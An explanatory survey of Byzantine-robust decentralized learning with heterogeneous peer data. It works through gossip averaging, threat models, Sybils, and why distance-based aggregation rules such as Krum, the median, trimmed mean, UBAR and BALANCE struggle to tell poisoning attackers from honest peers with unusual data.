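# Byzantine-robust decentralized learning when peers hold different data

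## How do peers train a model without a server, and what can a malicious peer do?

In decentralized learning, many participants, called peers, train a model together without a central server and without handing over their data. The peers may be phones, hospitals, sensors or vehicles. Each one trains on its own private data, sends the resulting model to the peers it is linked to (its neighbours), and combines the models it receives with its own. The method grew out of federated learning, which Google proposed for training on the data of device users. In federated learning, a server sends out one shared model, collects the versions that the devices have trained, and averages them. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, point out that this server is a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure. Somebody also has to pay for it. Yang,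 Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, use "distributed" for systems with a coordinating server and "decentralized" for systems without one, but warn that other authors swap the two words or treat them as synonyms.

Without a server, there is no single place where an operator can inspect everything the peers send. Each peer must decide which models to use based only on its neighbours' messages and its own data. Some neighbours may be malicious, but honest ones may also send unusual models because their data differ from other peers' data.

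### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. Peer i has parameters xᵢ and a loss fᵢ(x), which is the average error that a model with parameters x makes on peer i's data. A round goes as follows.

1. Peer i draws a small random batch of its data and computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It moves a short way in the opposite direction: yᵢ = xᵢ − η gᵢ, where η is the learning rate. This is a step of stochastic gradient descent.
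2. It sends yᵢ to its neighbours and receives their models.
3. It applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns its own model and the received ones into a new xᵢ.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) uses this order. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) puts the averaging first and allows several local steps per round. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a peer averages the old models and subtracts a gradient computed at its own old model in a single step. The order matters little for security, because in every version one peer's numbers enter another peer's model during aggregation, and the defences are applied at that step.

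### Gossip averaging

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted average:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ

The sum runs over peer i and its neighbours, and the weights are positive and add up to one. Gossip averaging repeats this step across the network. As an example without training, consider three peers in a line, A–B–C, whose "models" are the single numbers 0, 3 and 9. A common choice of weights, the Metropolis rule, gives each link the weight 1/(d + 1), where d is the larger of the two peers' neighbour counts. The remaining weight goes to the peer's own model. B has two neighbours, so both links get 1/3. That leaves a weight of 2/3 for A's and C's own models and 1/3 for B's.

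In the first round A moves to 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1, B moves to (0 + 3 + 9)/3 = 4, and C moves to 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 7.

| Round | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 |

A and C never exchange messages, but C's 9 still affects A's number through B. The mean stays at 4 because the weights are symmetric, meaning that A gives B's number the same weight that B gives A's.

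The peers can lose that symmetry if each one takes the plain average of its own model and its neighbours'. Palmieri and colleagues show that a peer's long-run influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. In the line of three, the influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the peers settle at 27/7, or about 3.86. B has more influence only because it is in the middle. The effect is small here, but in a network with a few hubs that have many neighbours, the data at a hub can count for far more than the data at the edge.

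When the peers train as well as average, their models never agree completely. Averaging gradually removes the differences between their starting models, but each round of local steps adds new differences wherever the peers' gradients differ.

### When honest peers hold different data

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every peer's dataset looks like a random draw from one common pool, and non-i.i.d. when the datasets come from different distributions. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists differences in labels, features and quantity.

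With handwritten digits, one peer may hold only the digits 0 to 4 and another only 5 to 9, which is class imbalance between peers. Or both may hold sevens, but with the sevens crossed in only one peer's data, which is a difference within a class. *Bristle* (Verbraeken, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2021) describes a defence for decentralized learning on mobile devices that allows class imbalance but assumes that the samples within each class follow the same distribution at every peer. The defence needs this assumption because each peer tests the models it receives class by class on its own samples, and a test on uncrossed sevens is poor evidence about a model that an honest peer trained on crossed ones.

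Researchers usually simulate non-i.i.d. data by splitting a public dataset unevenly among peers. One way is to use class shards, which means sorting the samples by class, cutting them into equal pieces, and giving each peer a few pieces. In one Bristle experiment with ten peers, peer i holds samples of the four digits i to i + 3 (wrapping around from 9 to 0), so four peers hold each digit.

The other way is Dirichlet sampling. For each class, the experimenter draws the peers' shares from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter α. A larger α spreads each class more evenly and a smaller α concentrates it on fewer peers, as *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) explains. With ten peers the average share is always 10%, but its standard deviation is about 21 percentage points at α = 0.1, 9 points at α = 1 and 1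 point at α = 100. *FedIDM* (2026), a defence for federated learning, reports tests at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. When α is small, a participant may see only some of the classes, and its gradients then point in a different direction even though it is honest. *SpectralKrum* (2025) treats this as the central difficulty.

Both recipes split a single dataset among the peers, so the peers hold different proportions of each class, but the examples within a class follow the same distribution for every peer. Experiments that use either recipe therefore don't test differences within a class, such as the crossed sevens.

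Theorists measure the differences between honest peers by their gradients. Let H be the set of honest peers and f_H the average of their losses. The heterogeneity is

ζ² = (1/|H|) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_H(x)‖², summed over the honest peers i.

Convergence proofs usually define ζ² as an upper bound on this quantity that must hold at every x. For example, if the three peers A, B and C have losses ½(x − a)² with a = 0, 3 and 9, their gradients are x, x − 3 and x − 9, and the mean gradient is x − 4. The deviations from that mean are 4, 1 and −5, so ζ² = (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14 for every x.

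Proofs treat ζ² separately from σ², the noise from computing gradients on small batches. A bigger batch lowers σ² but does not change ζ². Honest updates can differ even when ζ² = 0. Palmieri and colleagues note that gradients differ even with i.i.d. data, both because of batch noise and because the peers compute them at slightly different models.

Some recent defences still assume that honest peers hold similar data. Zhang and colleagues model honest peers as drawing their samples from one distribution and malicious peers as drawing theirs from others, so an unusual dataset marks a peer as malicious. This assumption may suit machines in one data centre that share out a common dataset, but it doesn't suit phones, because honest users often have different data.

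### What a Byzantine peer can do

The standard threat model takes its name from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat while some of them are traitors. Yang and colleagues contrast it with the milder crash-fault model, in which a faulty machine stops sending messages. A Byzantine machine keeps sending messages, which may contain anything.

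In decentralized learning, a Byzantine peer may send arbitrary parameters, collude with other Byzantine peers, and send a different model along each of its links. He and colleagues also assume that attackers know the data, models and algorithm of every honest peer. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) assume omniscient attackers too, in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. Bristle's threat model is somewhat weaker because its attackers cannot access honest peers' private samples. Despite their knowledge, attackers in He and colleagues' model cannot directly change an honest peer's parameters or tamper with messages between honest peers. Honest peers do not know which of their neighbours are Byzantine.

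A plain average offers no protection at all. Go back to the line A–B–C with the numbers 0, 3 and 9, and suppose that an attacker controls B. A gives B's model a weight of 1/3. To move A from 0 to 100, B sends 300. One message is enough, and any target will do. (Robust replacements for the average, such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, exist because of this weakness.)

A 300 is easy to spot among single digits, but B can also send −3 to A and 12 to C. A then moves to −1 and C to 10, so the two honest peers drift apart, whereas an honest B would have brought them closer, to 1 and 7. Each malicious message is 3 away from the recipient's own number. The honest message, 3, is 3 away from A's number and 6 away from C's, so by distance alone, C has more reason to suspect the honest message than the malicious one.

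A and C could catch B by comparing what they received, but they have no link. Secure broadcast protocols, which guarantee that everyone receives the same message, exist for networks where communication is unrestricted. On sparser networks, He and colleagues note, one alternative is to authenticate every message with digital signatures, but communication then grows quadratically and each peer needs a unique identity that all the others know. Their own analysis uses neither method, but it requires that the honest peers still form a connected network without the Byzantine peers and their links. The line of three fails this condition when B is Byzantine, and no aggregation rule can fix that because A and C have no reliable way to exchange information.

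Two simple attacks, label flipping and added noise, need no knowledge of other peers' data or models. In label flipping, the attacker relabels its own training data and then follows the normal training procedure. In the Bristle experiments, the attacker shifts every label by one, so threes become fours and nines become zeros. Werthenbach and Pouwelse use a targeted version that swaps the labels of two chosen classes. Either way, the poisoned model comes from real training, and it can differ from an honest model about as much as a model trained on unfamiliar data would.

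In the added-noise attack, a malicious peer adds noise to the parameters of the model it sends out instead of tampering with the training data. Widely spread noise can stop the peers from converging but is easy to notice. Narrow noise can also prevent convergence if its mean is slightly off zero, but the shifted mean then makes it detectable. Verbraeken and colleagues therefore test a variant that adds noise centred just below zero to half of the parameters and noise centred just above zero to the other half.

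### Fake identities and Byzantine weight

In an open network, one attacker can join under many names. These fake identities are called Sybils, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse call the links between Sybils and honest peers attack edges. Any defence that relies on a majority of the whole network fails against Sybils, because the attacker can keep adding them until they outnumber the honest peers. Admission controls can keep Sybils out, but they often make joining harder for honest newcomers or require an invitation, which slows adoption. Bristle's threat model allows an unlimited number of attackers, including Sybils.

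The share of Byzantine peers in the whole network is therefore a poor measure of danger. He and colleagues call it irrelevant and count weight instead. The Byzantine weight around an honest peer i is

δᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ, summed over its Byzantine neighbours j.

Byzantine peers raise δᵢ only through their links to honest peers, so a thousand Sybils linked only to one another leave it at zero for every honest peer. A single Byzantine peer linked to every honest peer raises δᵢ for all of them, and it can attack them all at once by sending each a different model.

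Under the Metropolis rule, a Byzantine neighbour can raise its own weight by under-reporting how many links it has, but a peer with d neighbours never gives any of them more than 1/(d + 1). One attacker among four neighbours therefore holds at most 1/5 of the weight, even if it creates many Sybils that have no link to the peer. But if six Sybils get links to a peer that has four honest neighbours, together they can hold up to 6/11. Extra identities thus help an attacker only if they get links to honest peers. Keeping Sybils from getting those links is a separate problem, which He and colleagues leave to other work.

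Gaucher and colleagues use link weights wᵢⱼ that need not sum to one and write the Byzantine weight as b(i). When every link has weight 1, b(i) is the number of Byzantine neighbours.

### How well the honest peers hang together

The same Byzantine weight does more harm in some networks than in others. To see why, write the gossip step as a correction to each peer's own model:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

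With unit link weights and a step size s of 1/3, this reproduces the table for A, B and C exactly. For all peers together the step is X ← X − sLX, where L is the Laplacian matrix of the network. Its diagonal holds each peer's total link weight, and its other entries are −wᵢⱼ. The Laplacian of a connected network has one eigenvalue equal to zero, which corresponds to full agreement. The next smallest, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity. It equals the lowest value that the ratio

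Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ²

can take, where the upper sum runs over the links, the lower sum over the peers, and the numbers xᵢ add up to zero without all being zero. The ratio is low when the peers disagree a great deal overall but hardly any link joins two peers that disagree.

If twelve honest peers are all linked to one another with unit weights, the ratio is 12 for every pattern of disagreement, so μ₂ = 12. The dumbbell network instead splits them into two fully linked groups of six, with one link between the groups. If every peer in one group has the value +1 and every peer in the other has −1, only the bridge joins peers that disagree. It contributes (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the numerator, and the denominator is 12, so the ratio is 4/12 and μ₂ is at most 1/3. (The exact value is 4 − √14, about 0.26.) The dumbbell has 31 links, a little under half of the full network's 66, but its algebraic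 connectivity is more than forty times lower because the missing links all ran between the two groups.

How fast the peers approach agreement depends on the spectral gap γ, which Gaucher and colleagues define as μ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. If s is one over that largest eigenvalue, each round of gossip multiplies the peers' distance from their average by at most 1 − γ. In the line of three, γ is 1/3, which is why the gaps in the table shrink by a third each round from the second round on. In the full network of twelve, γ is 1, so one round gives exact agreement. In the dumbbell, γ is about 0.033, and the slowest-fading disagreement, which is mostly between the two groups, takes about 20 rounds to halve.

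He et al. define γ by the shrinkage itself, using weights that sum to one and adding the weight each peer gives its Byzantine neighbors back to the peer's own model, so γ values from the two papers are not directly interchangeable. In their dumbbell network, with ten peers in each group, γ was 0.0154, and adding one more random link between the groups raised it to 0.0286.

Both μ₂ and γ describe the network of honest peers, with the Byzantine peers and their links removed. Honest peers can't compute either value because they don't know which peers are Byzantine. Both values also depend on where the attackers are. In the dumbbell, an attacker at one end of the bridge brings both to zero, while an attacker in the middle of one group hardly changes them. The limits on how many attackers a method can tolerate come from comparing the Byzantine weight with the honest peers' connectivity.

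### Two goals

The usual goal is to find the model that minimizes f_H, the average loss over all honest peers' data. A more modest goal is that no peer does worse than if it had trained alone.

A peer can meet the modest goal by ignoring every message. In one set of experiments, He and colleagues used a dumbbell network, two groups of peers joined by a single link, and gave one group the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. A peer that trains alone there can label at most about half of a balanced test set. To do better, it needs information from the other group, but the peer at the end of the link receives only one model from that group, and that model is the most unusual one it receives. Gaucher and colleagues define a criterion, r-robustness, that excludes the do-nothing solution. It requires communication to reduce the honest peers' mean squared distance from their original average to at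 most r times its earlier value, with r below 1. Peers that ignore one another don't meet it because their distance stays the same.

Defences differ in which goal they reach. Verbraeken and colleagues found that MOZI, a filter that keeps nearby models with a low loss on the peer's own samples, resisted attackers on non-i.i.d. data but never exceeded the accuracy a peer could reach with its own data. Bristle lets users choose the goal. Foreign classes are those for which a peer has too few samples to test a model, and users who have no interest in them can set their weight to zero.

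The goals can also conflict. For the three peers with losses ½(x − a)², the average loss is lowest at x = 4, where it is 7. A's own loss at that point is 8, but A could reach a loss of zero by training alone, at x = 0. Collaboration therefore gives A a worse model for its own data, although the model A would train alone has an average loss of 15 across all three peers, more than twice that of the shared model.

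## Why can distance not separate malicious models from honest ones trained on different data?

Byzantine-robust methods usually replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that gives little or no weight to models far from the rest. Researchers designed the best-known of these rules for a server that sees every participant's update, but a peer can also apply them to its own model and the ones it receives. Suppose at most f of these n models are malicious.

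- Krum outputs one of the n models unchanged. Each model's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 models nearest to it, and Krum picks the model with the lowest score.
- The coordinate-wise median treats every parameter separately and takes the middle one of the n values.
- The trimmed mean also treats every parameter separately. It drops the b largest and the b smallest values, with b at least f, and averages the rest.
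- The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance Σ‖v − xᵢ‖ to the n models. With only one parameter, it is the ordinary median.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning behind Krum, which is that even if Krum selects a malicious model, that model can do only limited harm because it resembles others that are probably honest.

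Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, adapted the trimmed mean to networks without a server. For each parameter k, peer j drops the b largest and the b smallest values it received, averages the remaining ones with its own value, and takes a gradient step:

[xⱼ]ₖ ← (1/(dⱼ − 2b + 1)) Σ [xᵢ]ₖ − η [∇fⱼ(xⱼ)]ₖ

Here dⱼ is the number of peer j's neighbours, and the sum runs over peer j and the dⱼ − 2b neighbours whose values remain. A neighbour's value can be kept for one parameter and removed for the next, but the peer always keeps its own value. Yang and colleagues note that the median or Krum could replace the trimmed mean in this scheme.

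All of these rules rely on honest models being close to each other, so that a model far from the others is probably malicious. The convergence proof for BRIDGE explicitly assumes that every peer draws its samples from the same distribution.

### Five models on a line

Suppose five peers are all linked to one another and each model has a single parameter. Three honest peers hold similar data and have the values 0, 0.2 and 0.4. A fourth honest peer holds different data and has the value 5. The fifth peer is an attacker and sends everyone the value 1. The mean of the four honest values is 1.4.

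With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each model by summing the squared distances to its two nearest models, then selects the model with the lowest score. The model at 0.2 is selected with a score of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The attacker scores 1.00 and the honest peer at 5 scores 37.16, so by Krum's measure the honest peer is far more suspicious than the attacker. The table compares each rule's result here with its result when the fourth peer also holds similar data and has the value 0.6.

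| | Fourth peer at 0.6 | Fourth peer at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mean | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain mean of all five | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| Median (also geometric median) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Krum | 0.2 or 0.4 (a tie) | 0.2 |

When the data are similar, every robust rule comes within 0.1 of the honest mean and beats the plain mean. With the fourth peer at 5, every robust rule is off by more than 0.8. The plain mean does well here only because the attacker sends such a moderate value. If it sent 300, the plain mean would be about 61 and the median would still be 0.4. The median is the same in both columns, and would be even if the fourth peer were at 5,000, so it discards almost everything that this peer learned from its unusual data.

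Setting a maximum distance would not let the peer at 0 separate the attacker from the fourth honest peer. The attacker is 1 away and the honest peer is 5 away, so any threshold that admits the honest peer also admits the attacker, and any threshold below 1 excludes both. The peer at 5 is in a worse position because its nearest neighbour is the attacker, which is 4 away, while its honest neighbours are 4.6, 4.8 and 5 away. Distance also has no direction. An attacker at −1 would be just as close to the peer at 0, but would pull it away from the honest mean instead of towards it.

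If the peers run BRIDGE with b = 1 and we leave out the gradient steps, the four honest peers move to 0.47, 0.53, 0.53 and 1.87. Their mean drops from 1.4 to 0.85 in one round. Plain gossip among them would have kept it at 1.4. The mean would drop to 0.85 even without the attacker, because BRIDGE trims the honest peer at 5.

### Distances between real models

Real models have many more parameters, which might make malicious models easier to distinguish by distance. Verbraeken and colleagues tested this with models from their experiments on handwritten digits. They measured the Euclidean distance from a model trained by a peer with non-i.i.d. data to two honest models, to an honest model trained on an entirely different data distribution, and to several malicious models. They trained all the models to convergence and averaged each distance over 100 runs.

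One of the malicious models, from an attack on the trimmed mean, was at a distance between those of the two honest models. A peer that accepted both honest models by distance would have accepted this one too. The distances are between output layers only, since Bristle peers exchange nothing else. They are also averages, which don't show how much single runs varied, and a peer that compares a handful of models once has noisier evidence. Very short and very long distances seemed more typical of malicious models, so distance still has some value as a rough guide.

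Malicious and honest gradients can overlap even under a simple attack. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) trained an image classifier with a server and ten participants, three of which were malicious and reversed the sign of their gradients. The data were strongly non-i.i.d. (Dirichlet sampling with α = 0.1). After 100 rounds, one honest participant's gradient was closer to a malicious participant's gradient than to another honest participant's.

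A filter can therefore reject useful updates from participants with rare data or accept malicious updates that resemble honest outliers, as the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes. Making the filter's threshold stricter reduces the second kind of mistake but increases the first. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) also reports that anomaly-based defences mistake legitimate updates for malicious ones when data are non-i.i.d. It proposes using remote attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running, so that the defence does not have to rely only on the values of the updates.

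### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

An attacker who expects a distance test can keep malicious models within the range of distances found among honest ones. Until 2019, defences generally assumed that an attacker had to change some parameters by a large amount. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters suffice if they stay within the ordinary variation among honest values and push in the same direction every round, so that the bias accumulates without any single message standing out. When data are i.i.d., attackers can estimate this variation from models they train themselves, without anyone else's data. With a fifth of the participants corrupt, the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, by 50%.

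Fang and colleagues' trimmed-mean attack works similarly. The attackers work out which way honest training would move each parameter, then push it the other way with values close enough to the honest ones that trimming does not cancel the effect.

The room for such attacks depends on how far the honest values are spread. In the example with five peers, an attacker can move the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 if the fourth honest peer is at 0.6. If that peer is at 5, the range runs from 0.2 to 1.87 and is more than eight times as wide. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, express this dependence as a bound that holds for many rules:

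‖output − honest mean‖ ≤ λ × (largest distance between two honest models)

The factor λ depends on the rule, but no rule can have a λ below f/(n − f), which is 1/4 for one attacker among five peers. The trimmed mean reaches this limit when models have one parameter. Its error is then guaranteed to be at most 0.15 with the fourth peer at 0.6, and at most 1.25 with the fourth peer at 5. A slightly modified version of Krum has a λ of about 2.15, so its guarantee allows an error of almost 11 with the fourth peer at 5. For models with many parameters, the λ derived in the paper for the trimmed mean is larger. Even with the lowest possible λ, the bound grows in proportion to the honest spread.

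Batch noise and differences in data both widen this spread. Larger batches and momentum, in which each peer sends a running average of its recent gradients, reduce only the noise. A peer that holds only sevens and eights is pulled towards those digits in every round, so averaging does not remove the pull.

Ergisi and colleagues' results for the "A Little Is Enough" attack fit this account. Three of the ten participants were malicious, and all participants used momentum and took ten local steps per round. The server mixed each gradient with its nearest neighbours before applying an aggregation rule. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, where random guessing scores 10.

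| Rule | I.i.d. data, attack | Non-i.i.d. data, no attack | Non-i.i.d. data, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.6 | 76.9 | 15.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.9 | 77.0 | 11.3 |
| Geometric median | 80.8 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Krum | 79.9 | 70.1 | 18.8 |

Without an attack, these rules were about 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on non-i.i.d. data than they were on i.i.d. data under attack. Attacking the non-i.i.d. runs lowered accuracy by another 50 points or more. In the i.i.d. case, robustness depended heavily on momentum. When the participants took a single local step per round and used no momentum, the attack reduced the accuracy of all four rules to 10% even on i.i.d. data, presumably because there was then enough batch noise to hide the malicious models.

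Verbraeken and colleagues found a similar contrast in learning without a server. The trimmed-mean attack did little damage against robust rules when every peer held all ten digits, but considerable damage when each peer held four. They attribute the difference to the greater distance between honest models, which lets malicious models deviate further without becoming outliers.

Momentum can also work less well when data differ. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), an attack designed to exploit heterogeneity severely degraded two methods in which each participant keeps its own running average. The more the participants' data differ, the more these averages differ. Methods that keep a single average at the server generally did better, but a decentralized network has no server.

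PRODIGY's defence also lowers the weight of updates that are suspiciously close to each other, because colluding attackers often send nearly identical ones. It reached 57.2% under the attack in the last column. However, when a peer has only one attacker among its neighbours, there is no second malicious update to match, and PRODIGY works best when the server knows how many attackers there are. Against reversed signs in the same setting, PRODIGY reached only 46.7%, while plain averaging reached 64.0%.

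Attackers can also all copy one honest participant, as in the mimic attack described in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020). Their updates are at distance zero from an honest update, so no test based only on the numbers can reject them without rejecting the original. The copies make that participant's data count several times, which causes the harm. With five attackers among 25 participants and i.i.d. data, every rule tested stayed above 90% accuracy on handwritten digits. With non-i.i.d. data, the geometric median fell to 79%, the coordinate-wise median to 64% and Krum to 37%, while plain averaging still reached 93%. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) includes the same kind of attack in its decentralized tests and notes that it amounts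 to duplicating the victim's training samples.

### Honest peers that shut one another out

Distance-based rules can fail even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example in which an odd number of participants alternately hold +1 and −1. The mean is close to zero, but no participant's value is, and Krum and both medians output whichever value has one more holder.

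They then trained on handwritten digits with 20 honest participants and a dataset in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy whether or not the participants' data were i.i.d. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median came close on i.i.d. data but fell to 90%, 80% and 83% on non-i.i.d. data. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, these scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

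In a sparse network, this kind of filtering can cut off whole groups of peers. He and colleagues tested this on a dumbbell network with no attackers, where each side held five of the ten digits. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and MOZI (which checks loss as well as distance) reached only about 50% accuracy, roughly what a peer can reach alone. ClippedGossip, which they proposed, limits the influence of distant models instead of discarding them, and its accuracy stayed close to that of plain gossip averaging.

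A peer at the end of the bridge has nine models from its own group and one from the other. If the trimmed mean drops even just the highest and lowest values for each parameter, it drops the foreign model's value wherever the two groups clearly differ. The link remains but carries almost no information between the groups, so the network is nearly disconnected for training purposes.

Giving peers i.i.d. data did not fully prevent this split in a similar test on CIFAR-10 by He and colleagues. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, they got over 80% accuracy when they averaged the models within each group, but below 30% when they averaged the models of all peers. The two groups had trained good models that were too different to combine. Once such groups diverge, each group's models are outliers to the other, and a distance-based rule helps keep them apart.

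### Bucketing and an extra link

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed for this problem, makes the inputs to the robust rule more alike. The server or peer divides the models into random groups of s, averages each group, and applies Krum, a median or another rule to the averages. This divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But a malicious model corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of malicious inputs can rise by up to a factor of s.

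Both effects appear in the example with five peers. With s = 2, the five models form two pairs with one left over. Averaged over all 15 groupings, the median rises from 0.4 to 0.62, which is closer to the honest mean of 1.4 but still less than half of it. The attacker affects one input in three instead of one in five.

On the attacker-free dumbbell, bucketing raised the trimmed mean above 50%, though it remained behind ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained only about one percentage point, and MOZI hardly changed. He et al. also added one random link between the groups, which sped up plain gossip and ClippedGossip but left the other three methods at 50%, because peers also discarded the other group's models that arrived over the new link. With both bucketing and the extra link, all three exceeded 50%.

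### When plain averaging does better

Filtering that shuts out honest peers may sometimes do more harm than the attackers would. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten peers that each held data for only one digit. One peer flipped its labels, changing digit b to 9 − b. They compared gossip averaging with five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, on two networks. Gossip averaging stayed accurate on both, but the robust rules were much less accurate than it on a fan-shaped network, where the honest peers form a line.

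Distance fails partly because honest gradients can also lie far from the average. When Peng and colleagues measured how far gradients lay from the honest mean with strongly non-i.i.d. data, the poisoned ones deviated about as much as the most unusual honest ones.

The rest depends on where the poisoned peers sit in the network. When peers' data differ strongly, the error of gossip averaging grows with the square of the poisoned share of the whole network. For the best robust rule in the class that Peng and colleagues analyse, it grows with the square of the largest poisoned share in any honest peer's neighbourhood. On the fan, the one poisoned peer is a tenth of the network but a third of some neighbourhoods. The guarantees for the robust rules do not apply to the fan, because the network of honest peers is too sparse.

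With i.i.d. data on the same network, robust rules such as IOS, which repeatedly discards outliers, did better than gossip averaging. The advantage of gossip averaging also depends on the attack being limited. A peer that trains on wrong labels can shift its model only so far and sends the same model to all its neighbours, while a Byzantine peer can send any model, and a different one to each neighbour.

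## How does a peer use distance to choose which received models to consider?

A peer can use distance to decide which received models to examine further. Distance takes little computation, although it can't determine which models are honest. If the peer measures from the mean or median of the received models, attackers can move that reference point by changing what they send. UBAR, BALANCE and Bristle avoid this by measuring from the peer's own model. UBAR takes a fixed number of the nearest models, BALANCE takes every model within a certain radius, and Bristle takes a random sample that includes some distant models.

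### UBAR keeps a fixed share of neighbours

Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed a two-stage rule called MOZI in *Towards Byzantine-resilient Learning in Decentralized Systems* (2020) and renamed it UBAR in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). In the first stage, peer i computes the distance ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ to each neighbour's model and keeps the nearest ρdᵢ models, where dᵢ is its number of neighbours and ρ is the share of them it believes to be honest. A peer with ten neighbours and a ρ of 0.4 keeps four models. In the second stage, the peer compares the losses of these models on its own data and averages those with low losses.

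The five-peer example from the last section shows how important the value of ρ is. The honest models are at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 5, and the attacker sends 1. Every honest peer has four neighbours, three of them honest, so the correct value of ρ is 3/4.

| Assumed honest share ρ | Kept by the peer at 0 | Kept by the peer at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.2 | attacker |
| 1/2 | 0.2, 0.4 | attacker, 0.4 |
| 3/4 (correct) | 0.2, 0.4, attacker | attacker, 0.4, 0.2 |
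| 1 | all four | all four |

Even with the correct share, the peer at 0 keeps the right number of models but includes the attacker's and drops the one from the honest peer at 5. The peer at 5, whose data are unusual, keeps the attacker's model at every setting because it is the closest to its own.

If a peer sets ρ too high, it keeps more models than it has honest neighbours, so some of them must be malicious, however extreme they are. Suppose the peer's own model is 0, its two honest neighbours send 0.2 and 0.4, and two attackers both send 300. With ρ = 3/4, the peer keeps three of the four models, including one 300, which only the loss test can still reject.

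Setting ρ too low keeps out more attackers but also more honest peers. Guo and colleagues assume that peers can judge before training how dangerous their surroundings are. If a peer can't, they suggest it assume that it has one honest neighbour and keep only the nearest model. In the table, this cautious setting works well for the peer at 0, but the peer at 5 keeps only the attacker's model.

If ρ is low enough that a peer drops at least one neighbour's model, it does so in every round, even when all its neighbours are honest. At the bridge of the dumbbell network, a peer first drops the only model it receives from the other group, which helps explain MOZI's poor result there. Guo and colleagues did not design the rule for such cases. Their experiments used i.i.d. data and ρ = 0.4 for all peers, and they leave non-i.i.d. data to future work.

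They also write that attackers can never manipulate a baseline trained on local data. That holds within a round, but the peer's model carries over to the next round. In their experiments, before the gradient step, half of each new model comes from the peer's old model and half from the neighbours' models it accepted. If a malicious model gets through both stages, it shifts the point from which the peer measures distances in the next round.

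### BALANCE accepts everything within a radius

BALANCE removes the need to guess how many neighbours are honest. In this rule, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, peer i first trains locally to get yᵢ and then accepts a neighbour's model yⱼ if

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ c · exp(−κt/T) · ‖yᵢ‖

The left side is the distance between the two models. On the right, ‖yᵢ‖ is the norm of the peer's own model (its distance from the point where all parameters are zero), t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. The constant c sets the starting radius as a fraction of the norm, and κ sets how quickly the radius shrinks. With the default values, c = 0.3 and κ = 1, the radius falls from 30% of the norm at the start of training to 18% halfway through and 11% at the end.

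This test limits both the norm and the direction of a received model. At the start, an accepted model has between 0.7 and 1.3 times the norm of the peer's own model and points at most about 17 degrees away from it. By the end, its norm must be within about 11% of the peer's own, and its direction within about 6 degrees.

The peer then combines its own model with the plain average of the accepted ones:

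xᵢ ← v yᵢ + (1 − v) × (average of the accepted yⱼ)

All the accepted models lie within the radius, so their average does too. With the default weight v = 0.5, aggregation can move a peer's model by at most half the radius in one round, however many attackers there are. That is 15% of the model's norm at the start and about 5.5% at the end. UBAR's distance stage has no such limit, as the case with attackers at 300 showed.

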